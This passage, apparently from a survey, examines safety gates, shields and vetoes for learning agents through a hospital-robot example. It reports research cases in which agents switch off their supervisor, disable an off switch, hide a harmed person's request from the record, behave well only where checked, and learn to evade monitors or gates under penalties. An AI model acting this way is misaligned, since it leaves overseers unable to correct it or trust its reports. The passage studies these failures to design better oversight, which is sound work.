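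Some margin is reasonable, because estimates are rarely good enough to separate 4% from 4.1%. But a generous margin can let the robot take a much riskier route when the safest one is just over the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000, and one route has a collision risk of exactly that while another has a risk of 1 in 200. The shield allows only the safer route. If that route's risk rises slightly, to 1.1 in 100,000, neither route passes and the fallback rule takes over. With $\kappa$ still at one percentage point, the robot may now take either route, even though one has 500 times the permitted risk. To avoid this, the designer should make $\kappa$ no larger than the threshold, at least for harm to patients. The robot should also call for help whenever the fallback rule applies, since it is already in a state the hospital wanted it to avoid.

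### How a large reward outbids a price

A designer could penalize a dangerous action instead of removing it. The difference is easy to calculate in a small world that Balogh (2026) built for *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. Balogh studies an earlier stage, in which a supervising network, the "mother", teaches a learning network to care about others before leaving it to act alone.

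In this world, people sometimes ask for water and the learner has two steps to bring it. Bringing clean water earns thanks worth $R = 3$. The learner also has a task of its own, which gives a reward of $r$ per step. If it is still working on that task when time runs out, the person goes thirsty, which counts as harm.

A fixed penalty $c$ lowers the value of neglecting the person to $r - c$. Neglect therefore pays better than helping once

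$$r > R + c$$

With a penalty of 10, the limit is 13. A task with a reward of 14 is still worth 4 after the penalty, which is more than the 3 the thanks are worth. Balogh checked penalties from 1 to 1,000 and found a limit each time, rising from 4 to 1,003.

Another possibility is a multiplicative gate, which multiplies the value of a harmful action by some number $g$ between 0 and 1. This value includes everything the learner expects to earn afterwards. Suppose the learner's own task pays 1 per step, and a reward one step later counts for 95% as much as a reward now. The later rewards are then worth about 31.2, so helping is worth $3 + 31.2 = 34.2$. If someone offers a one-off bonus $J$ for neglecting the person, a gate with $g = 0.5$ values neglect at

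$$0.5 \times (J + 1 + 31.2)$$

A bonus of 36 brings this to 34.1, which is just too little to make the learner let the person go thirsty. A bonus of 37 brings it to 34.6, which is enough. The table gives the limit for other settings, with the penalties converted to the same scale.

| Treatment of the harmful action | Neglect pays once the bonus exceeds |
|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 | 12 |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 1,002 |
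| Value multiplied by 0.5 | 36 |
| Value multiplied by 0.01 | 3,391 |
| Value multiplied by one millionth | 34 million |
| Action removed | No bonus is enough |

A permanent increase in the ordinary reward rate gives a learner less reason to neglect helping than a bonus does, because a learner that stops to help can return to the better-rewarded task one step later. A large enough increase makes neglect worthwhile only if $g$ is above about 0.936.

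Removing a forbidden action takes it out of the comparison, so its reward no longer matters. Balogh proves that if a gate leaves the values of permitted actions unchanged, and those values can be of any size, only removal always keeps the learner's choice among the permitted actions. If the gate may change those values too, it can instead squeeze the values of permitted actions into the range from 1 to 2 and those of forbidden actions into the range from 0 to 1, keeping the learner's order within each group, so that every permitted action ranks above every forbidden one.

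### When a penalty is enough

The proof assumes that rewards can be of any size, and many designers know that theirs cannot. If every action is worth between $-M$ and $M$ to the agent, a penalty works exactly when

$$c > 2M$$

In the worst case, the best permitted action is worth $-M$ and a forbidden one is worth $M$, so the penalty has to exceed $2M$. At exactly $2M$, the two can tie. The hospital robot can earn at most 10,000 units in a deployment. If it values every route between −10,000 and 10,000 before any penalty, a penalty of more than 20,000 makes it choose as it would under a veto.

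The hospital already counts a collision as a loss of 100,000, but the robot incurs that loss only if it hits someone. On a short cut with a 1 in 100,000 risk of collision, the expected loss is only 1. To work like a veto, the penalty has to apply every time the robot takes a forbidden action, whether or not an accident follows. The system then needs the same risk estimate and threshold that a gate would need.

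The argument also requires the agent to pick the action with the highest value after the penalty and to keep its value estimates within the bounds, but learning agents often do neither. In the Atari experiments, agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate even though the penalty was larger than anything they could earn. A bounded reward makes a penalty much easier to justify, but where a single lapse is a catastrophe, enforcing the rule at the moment of action is safer.

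### The poisoned water

In a richer version of Balogh's world, the water may be poisoned. The learner can then replace it, but this takes one of the two steps. Balogh grades every action from 0 to 1 by the harm it does, and the gate allows grades of 0.5 or more. With poisoned water and two steps left, the grades are:

| Action | Harm done at once | Harm that becomes unavoidable included |
|---|---|---|
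| Give the water | 0 | 0 |
| Do a fast version of the learner's own task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do the learner's own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

The fast task uses up all the remaining time, so the person goes thirsty at once. The ordinary task takes only one step and hurts nobody while it lasts, so a gate that measures immediate harm allows it. One step later, the water is still poisoned and there is no time to replace it, so the learner can only poison the person or let them go thirsty. A gate that counts harm that has become unavoidable allows the learner only to replace the water.

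This is a lookahead horizon like that of Brorholt and colleagues' shield, except that Balogh's calculation uses the worst thing that could happen next, however unlikely, while the shield weighs outcomes by their probability. If the learner reaches the last step with poisoned water, the gate allows the least harmful actions, as a shield with $\kappa$ at zero would, and the person goes thirsty.

In this world, doing ordinary work is the equivalent of waiting. If a gate replaced handing over the poisoned water with ordinary work, it would prevent the poisoning, but the person would go thirsty.

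### What happened in Balogh's tests

The main experiment tested whether the gate's judgements survive further learning. Balogh added a second small world in which the learner prepares a reply and may replace it before speaking, and in which one word is harmful if spoken aloud. Three networks first learned which actions to permit in both worlds. They then trained on another task, chosen to make them represent the harmful and harmless words similarly. A protective rule accepted each change to a network only if the network could still make every required judgement by a set margin. In one run it accepted 48 of 120 changes, many of them shortened.

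Afterwards, the networks acted on their learned judgements alone in 486 episodes, 270 in the speech world and 216 in the water world. They completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in any of the 486. In 54 of the water episodes someone went thirsty, because the episode began with poisoned water and only one step left. Without the protective rule, two networks came to forbid every action in some states, and the third permitted the harmful word in 18 states.

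The 486 episodes consist of 162 starting situations, each run with three networks. They cover every situation with an open request and two to four people, so chance plays little part in the result, but it says nothing about situations outside those two worlds. Balogh also compared different gates from the same 162 starting points, with the learner's own task paying 60:

| Gate | Episodes with avoidable harm | Learner's average reward |
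|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 68.67 |
| Immediate harm only | 18 | 35.52 |
| Exact calculation of later harm | 0 | 22.73 |
| Learned network | 0 | 22.73 |

All 18 failures of the short-sighted gate occurred during ordinary work, when the water was poisoned and two steps were left. The two gates that prevented all avoidable harm also reduced the learner's reward by two thirds. The loss came from serving other people, because the learner's own task gives it 20 times as much reward as their thanks.

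An earlier test, whose criteria Balogh had fixed in advance, did not pass overall. With the veto, the learner poisoned no one in any of five runs. Without it, the learner was still poisoning people in three runs at the end of the first phase, because it kept habits it had formed earlier, even though the network's judgement of poisoning was correct. That is good evidence for enforcing a judgement at the moment of action. But this version graded only immediate harm, and in one of the five runs with the veto, the learner repeatedly let people go thirsty when it could have helped.

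The guarantees depend on conditions that a hospital would struggle to meet. People supplied the list of harms and the model of what each action leads to, and Balogh assumed that nothing could tamper with the gate. When two people could ask for water at the same time, the old judgements became unreliable. With four people in the world, they permitted 96 unsafe combinations of situation and action. In another trial, the learner could hide a thirsty person's request from the record. A gate that had learned from reports allowed this, and reported harm was zero while real harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. A gate that judged the person's actual state kept harm at the unavoidable level.

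The supervisor was also unprotected. In one version, the learner could switch the mother off during training, which was worthwhile once its own task was worth more than about 3.7 per step. When the task was worth 6, the learner frequently switched her off in all five runs in which a harmful proposal ended its attempt. The learner cannot take an action that has been removed, however large the reward, but a large reward can make it worthwhile to disable whatever removes the action, so the gate has to block that as well.

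### No effect before the verdict

A veto works only if it arrives before the action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, places commitment at the last point where the system can still withhold the effect. *Cordon* (2026) places it where an effect becomes permanent or visible to the outside world, and an automatic undo can no longer reverse it. By that definition, a 48-hour recovery period for a deleted database postpones commitment to the deletion but not the loss of service, which customers notice at once.

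Because checks take time, designers are often tempted to start actions early. Some systems guess an agent's next call from its past calls and run it before the agent has finished choosing. A wrong guess wastes a little computing if the call is a web search, but it moves money if the call is a bank transfer. In *SPECMEM*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated streams of 400 calls, many of them irreversible. Running every guess early caused 124 wrong irreversible actions per stream. Running irreversible guesses early only when the system was confident still caused 40. There were none when every call labelled irreversible was held until the agent confirmed it, which the design guarantees if the labels are right. This rule delayed about 41 correct calls per stream, while about 214 harmless ones could still run early.

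Confidence was a poor guide to whether a guess was right, because an outdated guess can closely resemble the right one. In recorded data, some wrong guesses had a similarity score of 0.9995 out of 1. The system in *AOSpec* (2026) also runs actions early, but only where it can isolate and undo their effects.

The same problem arises when the check runs alongside the agent. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, offers blocking checks, which finish before the agent starts, and parallel checks, which save time. It recommends blocking checks when starting the agent first would be too costly or risky. A parallel check can flag an effect that occurs before its verdict, but can't prevent it. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) gives the same warning about agents that observe, reason and act at the same time, since they may take a harmful action before a slower monitor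 can intervene.

The gate should cover side effects too. Suppose the hospital robot tells the ward that adrenaline is on its way while the gate is still checking the short cut. A nurse hears the message and doesn't fetch another dose. If the gate then vetoes the short cut, the robot has already done harm, even though it hasn't moved. The message has to wait until the route is approved, or go through a gate of its own. When an agent takes several steps in parallel, the gate should also check them together. Two routes through a narrow corridor may each be safe alone but unsafe if two robots take them at the same time.

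An action can also be checked too early. Santos-Grueiro studied software agents that receive approval for an action but carry it out later, when the approval may have been withdrawn. In tests on coding tasks, three models made 12 attempts to publish their work after the owner had revoked permission. A service that checked only whether the files had changed published all 12, while one that checked the approval in the same indivisible step as the publication published none. The extra check took less than a millisecond on average.

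A robot cannot check a movement and complete it in a single step. The corridor may be empty when the gate approves the short cut, and a patient may step out of a side room two seconds later. The gate therefore has to approve the journey in short stretches, each no longer than the distance the robot can see is clear, and check again before the next. At 1 metre per second on a dry floor, the robot needs half a metre to stop, plus the distance it covers while the gate is working. A gate that takes 0.6 seconds, like one of the learned guards for software agents, increases the total from 0.5 to 1.1 metres. If a verdict is late, the robot should start braking without waiting for it.

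## What the agent learns from being blocked

A veto may leave the robot waiting at a junction. The robot learns from stored records of what it did and what followed, so the designer has to decide what to record after a veto. That decision affects whether the robot proposes the same short cut again and what it would do if the gate failed.

### Four ways to record a veto

Many learning agents keep a value for each action in each state, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects the value after every step:

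$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the new state. The discount $\gamma$ sets how much a reward counts when it comes one step later, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the value moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose the robot values the shortcut at 10, the long way round at 8 and waiting at 6, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.5$. It proposes the shortcut, but the gate makes it wait, so it receives no reward and stays at the same junction.

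One option is to record the blocked proposal with a penalty. If the penalty is 5, the new evidence is $-5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 4$, and the short cut's value drops from 10 to 7, so the robot now prefers the long way round. If it still tries the short cut occasionally, the short cut's value settles at $-5 + 0.9 \times 8 = 2.2$.

*Record the proposal with no change of state.* The new evidence is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the value drops only to 9.5. It takes five vetoes to push the short cut's value below that of the long way round, and it settles at 7.2, or 90% of the best action's value. The robot learns that proposing the short cut wastes a moment, but it learns nothing about danger. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, point out that $\gamma$ is usually 0.99 or more in practice, which makes the difference between the two values tiny. At 0.99, the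 robot would need 45 vetoes before it preferred the long way round.

If the robot records the substitute action, it updates the value of waiting and leaves the short cut at 10. The evidence for waiting is also 9, because the formula treats the short cut as available on the next step. After two vetoes, the value of waiting has risen from 6 to 8.25, which puts it above the long way round, the only route that would complete the delivery.

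*Leave the event out.* Nothing changes, so the robot keeps proposing the short cut.

| Record | Short cut after one veto | Short cut after many |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal with a penalty of 5 | 7 | 2.2 |
| Proposal, no change of state | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Substitute | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |

Masking avoids the deadlock without a penalty. The robot chooses only among permitted actions, and Krasowski and colleagues describe a matching update that takes the maximum over those actions alone. Waiting is then worth $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, less than the 8 for the long way round, so the robot takes the long way. The blocked short cut keeps its value of 10, but this no longer affects the robot's choices or updates while the gate is running.

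The record can also mislead when the substitute action is useful. If the gate sends the robot the long way round but the result is recorded under the short cut, both actions end up with a value of 8. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call a version of this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). When a gate reduces every excessive speed to 0.6 metres per second, proposals of 0.7 and 2 metres per second have identical results, so the robot has no reason to prefer the smaller excess. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained this way often did better than agents trained with a constant penalty or none.

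Krasowski and colleagues also compared ways of recording a blocked action on their simulated drone. Recording the proposal with a penalty gave the fewest interventions and the highest reward, which was even above the average for agents with no gate. Recording the safe substitute helped when the gate picked the nearest safe action, but hurt when it picked a safe action at random. One likely reason is that on-policy algorithms assume the recorded actions came from the agent's current policy, and a random substitute often breaks that assumption. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that came from elsewhere. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) gives similar advice, and suggests that an off-policy learner can treat the gate as an expert to learn from.

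### Agents whose actions are modified

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out what several learning methods do in the long run when something changes their actions. They extended the usual model of an agent and its environment with a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that the agent ends up executing action $a$ in state $s$ if its policy is $\pi$. Without a gate, this is simply the policy's own probability of choosing $a$. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere before deciding whether to let it act.

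Three of the methods they studied record the executed action, $A_t$, and use the same update:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \tfrac{1}{N}\bigl[R_t + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1},A') - Q(S_t,A_t)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the number of times the agent has executed that action in that state. The methods differ only in $A'$, the assumed next action. A fourth method, evolution strategies, tests whole policies and favours those that collect the most reward.

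| Method | Next action assumed in the update | Response to the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest value | Ignores it |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores it |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one executed, after any modification | Seeks states where the gate interferes less |
| Evolution strategies | None | Adapts in any way that raises reward |

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nothing modified their actions. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications of later actions but not of the present one. It converges only if its equations have a solution, which they sometimes don't. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but doesn't adapt to modifications, contrary to earlier researchers' suspicion that on-policy methods adapt and off-policy methods don't.

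The proofs require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A gate that always blocks an action rules this out, so the theorem doesn't cover the value Q-learning will give that action. In the example above, the shortcut keeps whatever value it had before the first veto.

In the main experiment, an agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and got the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task gave a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring added 1 in either place. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor made the agent abort, with a penalty of 3. Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs. The average rewards in the last column follow from these rules.

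| Agent | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| An honest agent, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well only where the supervisor checked. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent may be preferable despite its terrible score, because it exposes the flaw in the rewards to anyone watching.

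Two further tests showed that ignoring modifications has a drawback. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two methods disabled it. In the other test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank, while the other two abstained. Methods that ignore modifications treat the agent's loss of control over its own actions the same way as a supervisor's intervention.

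A designer can separate the two cases by choosing which action to record. If a drunken step is recorded with the action the agent chose, the stumbling becomes part of how the world responds, and even Q-learning learns to avoid it. The hospital robot would record the proposed speed when a worn wheel slows it down, and the executed action when the gate intervenes. This works only if the robot can tell a worn wheel from a veto.

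### Learning from rejected actions

Seurin and colleagues wanted an agent to learn quickly which actions a system would reject. Their agent receives a signal with each proposal, 0 if the system accepts it and 1 if the system rejects it. Training then adds a term called the frontier loss:

$$J = Q(s,a^-) - \min_{a \in V(s)}\bigl[Q(s,a) - m\bigr]$$

Here $a^-$ is the rejected action, $V(s)$ is the set of valid actions, and $m$ is a small margin. Whenever $J$ is positive, training lowers the rejected action's value relative to the valid ones. With the robot's values above and a margin of 0.1, the short cut's value has to fall below 5.9, just under the value of waiting.

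The formula needs the full set of valid actions, but an agent usually tries only one action in each state and may never see that state again. Seurin and colleagues therefore trained a second network on the signals collected so far to predict which actions are valid.

The method was tested in a maze and a text game. In the maze, the agent had 15 actions, and each room's colour determined which three worked. An ordinary Q-learning network reached the exit only 20% of the time and kept repeating rejected actions. In the text game, it finished about half the time. In both games, the frontier loss reduced rejected actions and led to good policies sooner, even though the second network was inaccurate at first.

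Those rejected actions were useless rather than dangerous, such as picking up a sword in a room without one, so it was safe to assume that every rejected action was worse than every valid one. A hospital gate can also block safe actions. If it vetoed a safe, useful short cut, the frontier loss would teach the robot to rank that short cut below waiting in the corridor. The second network could then extend the mistake to corridors that look similar, including some where the gate would have allowed the robot through.

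### Intrinsic fear

An agent can learn to avoid a danger and later forget it, as the Pong agents in the blocker experiments did. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) set out to prevent this forgetting, because the agent has to suffer the catastrophe again to relearn the danger.

Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the system stores the states just before it in a danger memory that it never empties. Earlier states go into a safe memory. Each round of training draws half its examples from each memory, so the old dangers stay in view however rare they have become. The learning update then subtracts a penalty from its usual target $y$:

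$$y_{\text{fear}} = y - \lambda F(s')$$

$F(s')$ is the estimated probability of catastrophe from the new state, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 1,000, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. But the bound is useless when good work regularly takes the agent close to danger, as it does for the hospital robot, which has to pass patients all day.

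In the simplest test, a player on a hill earned more at greater heights and died by walking off the edge. An ordinary network quickly learned to turn back before the edge, but after more training it always walked uphill and died. Agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying after at most 14 attempts. Replaying past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, didn't help.

Performance depended heavily on the fear radius. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, some agents failed because the fear model flagged danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. A radius of 20 worked much better. In the Atari game Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear died less often and scored higher. In Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often as agents without it.

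Intrinsic fear can't prevent the first catastrophe, because the danger memory is empty until one happens. A gate could fill that memory with vetoed proposals, which would provide examples without anyone being hurt. Storing them would also preserve the warnings through later training, as Balogh's protective rule does by different means. But the fear model would learn the gate's mistakes, and a large reward can still outweigh the fear penalty.

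### Relying on the gate

A gate can hide an agent's bad habits throughout training. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots with a filter that corrected every unsafe movement. When they removed the filter, robots trained with one common learning algorithm collided in 98% of episodes.

They give two reasons. The robots overvalued unsafe proposals because these had led to safe results. The filter had also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so they had no experience of handling one.

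Their remedy deals with each cause separately. The robots learn values only from the safe actions they executed, not from untested proposals. The training program also generates artificial near-collisions, runs the filter on each, and trains the robots to imitate the actions it returns. No robot has to approach an obstacle to get these examples.

Robots that were trained this way and sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter. Versions that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes in the most crowded setting. A policy trained with three robots also worked without collisions in teams of up to eight. The record over 1,800 episodes is a large improvement on 98%, but the true rate could still be as high as one collision in every 600 episodes, which is far too high for a hospital.

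Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from imperfect imitation, for robots that control their speed directly. The filter lets a robot approach an obstacle at a speed of at most $\alpha$ times the remaining distance to a safety margin. If the trained policy never exceeds that speed by more than $\bar\nu$, the robot never crosses the margin by more than

$$\bar\nu / \alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 per second and an excess of 0.05 metres per second, the robot can go at most 5 centimetres into the margin, however long it runs. This guarantee holds only if the errors stay within their limit in every state the robot reaches.

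An agent that depends on the gate need not perform any worse while the gate stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed behind the same filter can still reach the best safe policy, provided that the filter prevents every violation and interferes no more than necessary. But real gates sometimes fail. If the robot has come to propose a short cut with a 1 in 1,000 collision risk at every junction, and the gate fails for ten junctions, the chance of a collision during the failure is about 1%, which is the hospital's entire risk budget. For a robot that proposed such a short cut at only one junction in a hundred, the chance would be about 0.01%.

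### Blocked tool calls

Few researchers have trained language-model agents behind a gate and then removed it. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did so in *SiLR* with the model Qwen3-8B, which had to bring a simulated power grid back within safe limits. The gate tried each proposed tool call on a copy of the grid and rejected any that overloaded another line or made an existing overload appreciably worse.

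The researchers trained three versions behind the same gate but with different rewards, and tested them without it:

| Reward during training | Recoveries without the gate |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 77.8% |
| Change in each line's overload | 84.4% |
| The gate's graded verdict | 73.3% |
| Number of overloads removed | 66.7% |

Two of the three rewards made the model perform worse than it did without training. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as dependence on the gate. The successful reward gave the model more information about the harm, including whether an action had made a remaining overload worse. The model trained with that reward recovered 14 of 15 new scenarios, while the untrained model recovered nine. The test was small and used only one simulator, but the results suggest that a model learns more from information about the harm than from verdicts.

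Explaining a block also helps an agent within a single task, without any training. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. The fuller message reduced repeated blocked calls and raised task success for four of five models. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents revised their plans 31 times after safety feedback and never switched to a different unsafe tool call. This is reassuring, but 31 revisions are too few to rule out a switching rate of nearly 10%, and an agent has little reason to evade the gate if it gets no reward for doing so.

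Training can give an agent an incentive to defeat its monitor. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on tasks where it could cheat, with a monitor that flagged suspicious outputs. The monitor flagged completed outputs rather than blocking actions, but the training choice was similar, since a flagged output could be penalised or left out of training. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also increased the model's incentive to defeat the monitor. When the monitor read the model's internal activity, leaving out flagged outputs stopped the model from learning to disguise that activity, although the monitor still missed some cheating. When the monitor was another language model, leaving out flagged outputs brought no benefit.

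Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to exploit. This may help explain why penalties have had different results in other studies. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), where training had access to the true outcome, penalties held cheating below 20% and reduced it on other coding tests, in one case from 38% to 15%. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which used a language model as the judge, a penalised model still cheated 31.6% of the time.

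### Indifference or caution

An agent that doesn't learn from vetoes is easier to supervise. It keeps proposing dangerous actions openly, so the hospital can count them, and the vetoes give it no reason to hide from the gate or disable it. But it also doesn't become more cautious, so safety depends entirely on the gate. It can still exploit loopholes, too. The Road Runner agent found the corner at the top of the screen because it earned points there, and it would have had the same reason to go there if its record had contained no vetoes.

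An agent penalized for vetoes may learn to be more careful, but it can also reduce its penalties by evading the vetoes. Suppose a robot can take two equally dangerous shortcuts, and the veto system's camera covers only one of them. Penalties lower the value the robot assigns to the visible shortcut, while the hidden one keeps its high value until somebody is hurt. If the robot switches to the hidden shortcut, it receives fewer vetoes, just as it would if it had learned to drive safely.

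If the gate will always be running and the agent cannot influence it, the evidence favours indifference, with blocked actions masked so that they don't distort the other values. If the gate might fail, the agent needs some caution of its own. Gadipudi and colleagues' approach seems the safest way to teach this, because the designer picks the dangerous situations and the robot can't avoid them by going somewhere else. In either case, the hospital should keep the gate on and have someone independently check a sample of the routes it allows. If vetoes become rarer while the allowed routes become more dangerous, the robot is learning to evade the gate.

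## Learning by abstaining and by asking for help

A gate needs some sign that an action is dangerous, such as an overseer's label or a model of the building. Without such a sign, a robot cannot learn safely by itself. It can do better if it can take a harmless action instead or ask somebody for help, and researchers have proved how much each option helps.

### Two untried actions

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent chooses between two actions, one leading to a high reward at every later step and the other to a low one, and neither can be undone. The agent has tried neither action and has no information to tell them apart, so it can only guess. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and there are 10,000 steps, it loses about 5,000 units of reward on average, and nothing it learns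 afterwards reduces the loss. Taking neither action would avoid the low reward but also forgo the high one.

The usual assumption that every mistake is recoverable removes the problem of catastrophe. Some performance measures make this assumption implicitly by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state. An agent in Hell then gets a perfect score, because no policy could do better there. Other researchers give the agent enough knowledge in advance to avoid catastrophe, such as a complete list of forbidden actions or a policy that is certain to be safe.

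### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved what happens to an agent that has none of this protection and still has to find the best policy. Let $V^\pi(h_t)$ be the reward that the agent's policy $\pi$ can expect from step $t$ onwards, given its history $h_t$. Later rewards count for less, and the scale runs from 0 to 1. Let $V^*(h_t)$ be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The agent is *asymptotically optimal* if

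$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

with probability 1 in every environment that a computer program could simulate. This looks like a modest demand. The agent may take as long as it likes, and its past mistakes don't count, because both values start from where it is now.

The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Under that assumption, any event you could name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. For example, the agent either ends up destroyed or reaches a point after which it has no recurring opportunity to destroy itself.

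The proof depends on a possible reward that the agent can never rule out. Suppose the agent has pressed an unmarked button five times and nothing good has happened. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the sixth press. A program could simulate that environment, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there too. If the agent never pressed the button again, it would behave the same way in both environments and miss the maximum reward forever in the second. So it has to press a sixth time, and then the same argument applies to the seventh. Cohen and colleagues show that the agent must repeat every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognisable situation that keeps coming back.

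Some of those courses of action are dangerous. If one of them destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance of surviving $k$ attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

which shrinks to zero as the attempts continue. With a risk of 1 in 100,000, a million attempts leave a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

The only other outcome is that the agent stops encountering dangerous opportunities. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an agent in the real world would have to lose many ordinary abilities to make self-destruction impossible.

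The theorem covers any event, including a collision with a patient. A robot with this guarantee either hits someone eventually or loses every recurring opportunity to do so. A gate that never fails would produce the second result. But the theorem also covers the gate's failure, and a robot that tries everything will keep trying whatever might switch the gate off.

The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction happens, and it could be long after any hospital robot has stopped working. The theorem also requires the agent to be optimal in every computable environment, a requirement that a designer can drop. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough up would lead to flight, but never tested it and so never found out. An agent that weighs probabilities can also choose to leave a dangerous question unanswered. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every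 computable hypothesis, may stop exploring once the risk outweighs the likely gain.

Cohen and colleagues show how this can happen with a small example. A safe action always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, though the agent gives a 50% chance that the date never comes. A reward one step later counts for 90% as much. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

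$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent sticks to the safe action. It may be giving up a better reward forever, but that is a reasonable price when some untried actions are fatal.

### Committing or abstaining

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act. In each round, the agent observes a situation $x$, described by $n$ numbers. It then either commits, by carrying out a policy it already has, or abstains. If it abstains, its reward is always 0, and it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had committed. If it commits, its reward is at most 1, but its possible losses are unlimited.

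The agent starts with one piece of good news. When all $n$ numbers are zero, the situation is completely familiar and committing pays on average. Distance from that point measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The average reward for committing, $r(x)$, also cannot change too abruptly:

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between two situations, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the reward can change with distance. If $L$ is 1, moving one unit away from a familiar situation can lower the reward by at most one unit.

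Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent in this position has to be cautious. Suppose very unfamiliar situations are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, and the reward for committing is $1 - L\|x\|$. An agent that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Standard bandit algorithms begin this way, by trying every option once. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first doesn't help, and neither does committing only a fixed fraction of the time, so the agent has to consider how unfamiliar the present situation is.

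Caution isn't always enough either. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, $L$ is 1, and every situation is at a distance of 10,000. The policy may give a reward of 1 every time, or its reward may fall with distance to −9,999. Committing once would show which is true, but the agent could lose 9,999 units of reward. If it never commits, it could miss out on 10,000 units, one for each round. Whatever the agent does, its regret in one of the two cases is about as large as the number of rounds, so average regret doesn't shrink towards zero. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should always abstain here.

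### A trusted region divided into bins

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm can learn. It draws a trusted region around the familiar point, with a radius of $\ln T$ for $T$ rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into bins, which are small cubes with sides of length

$$w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$$

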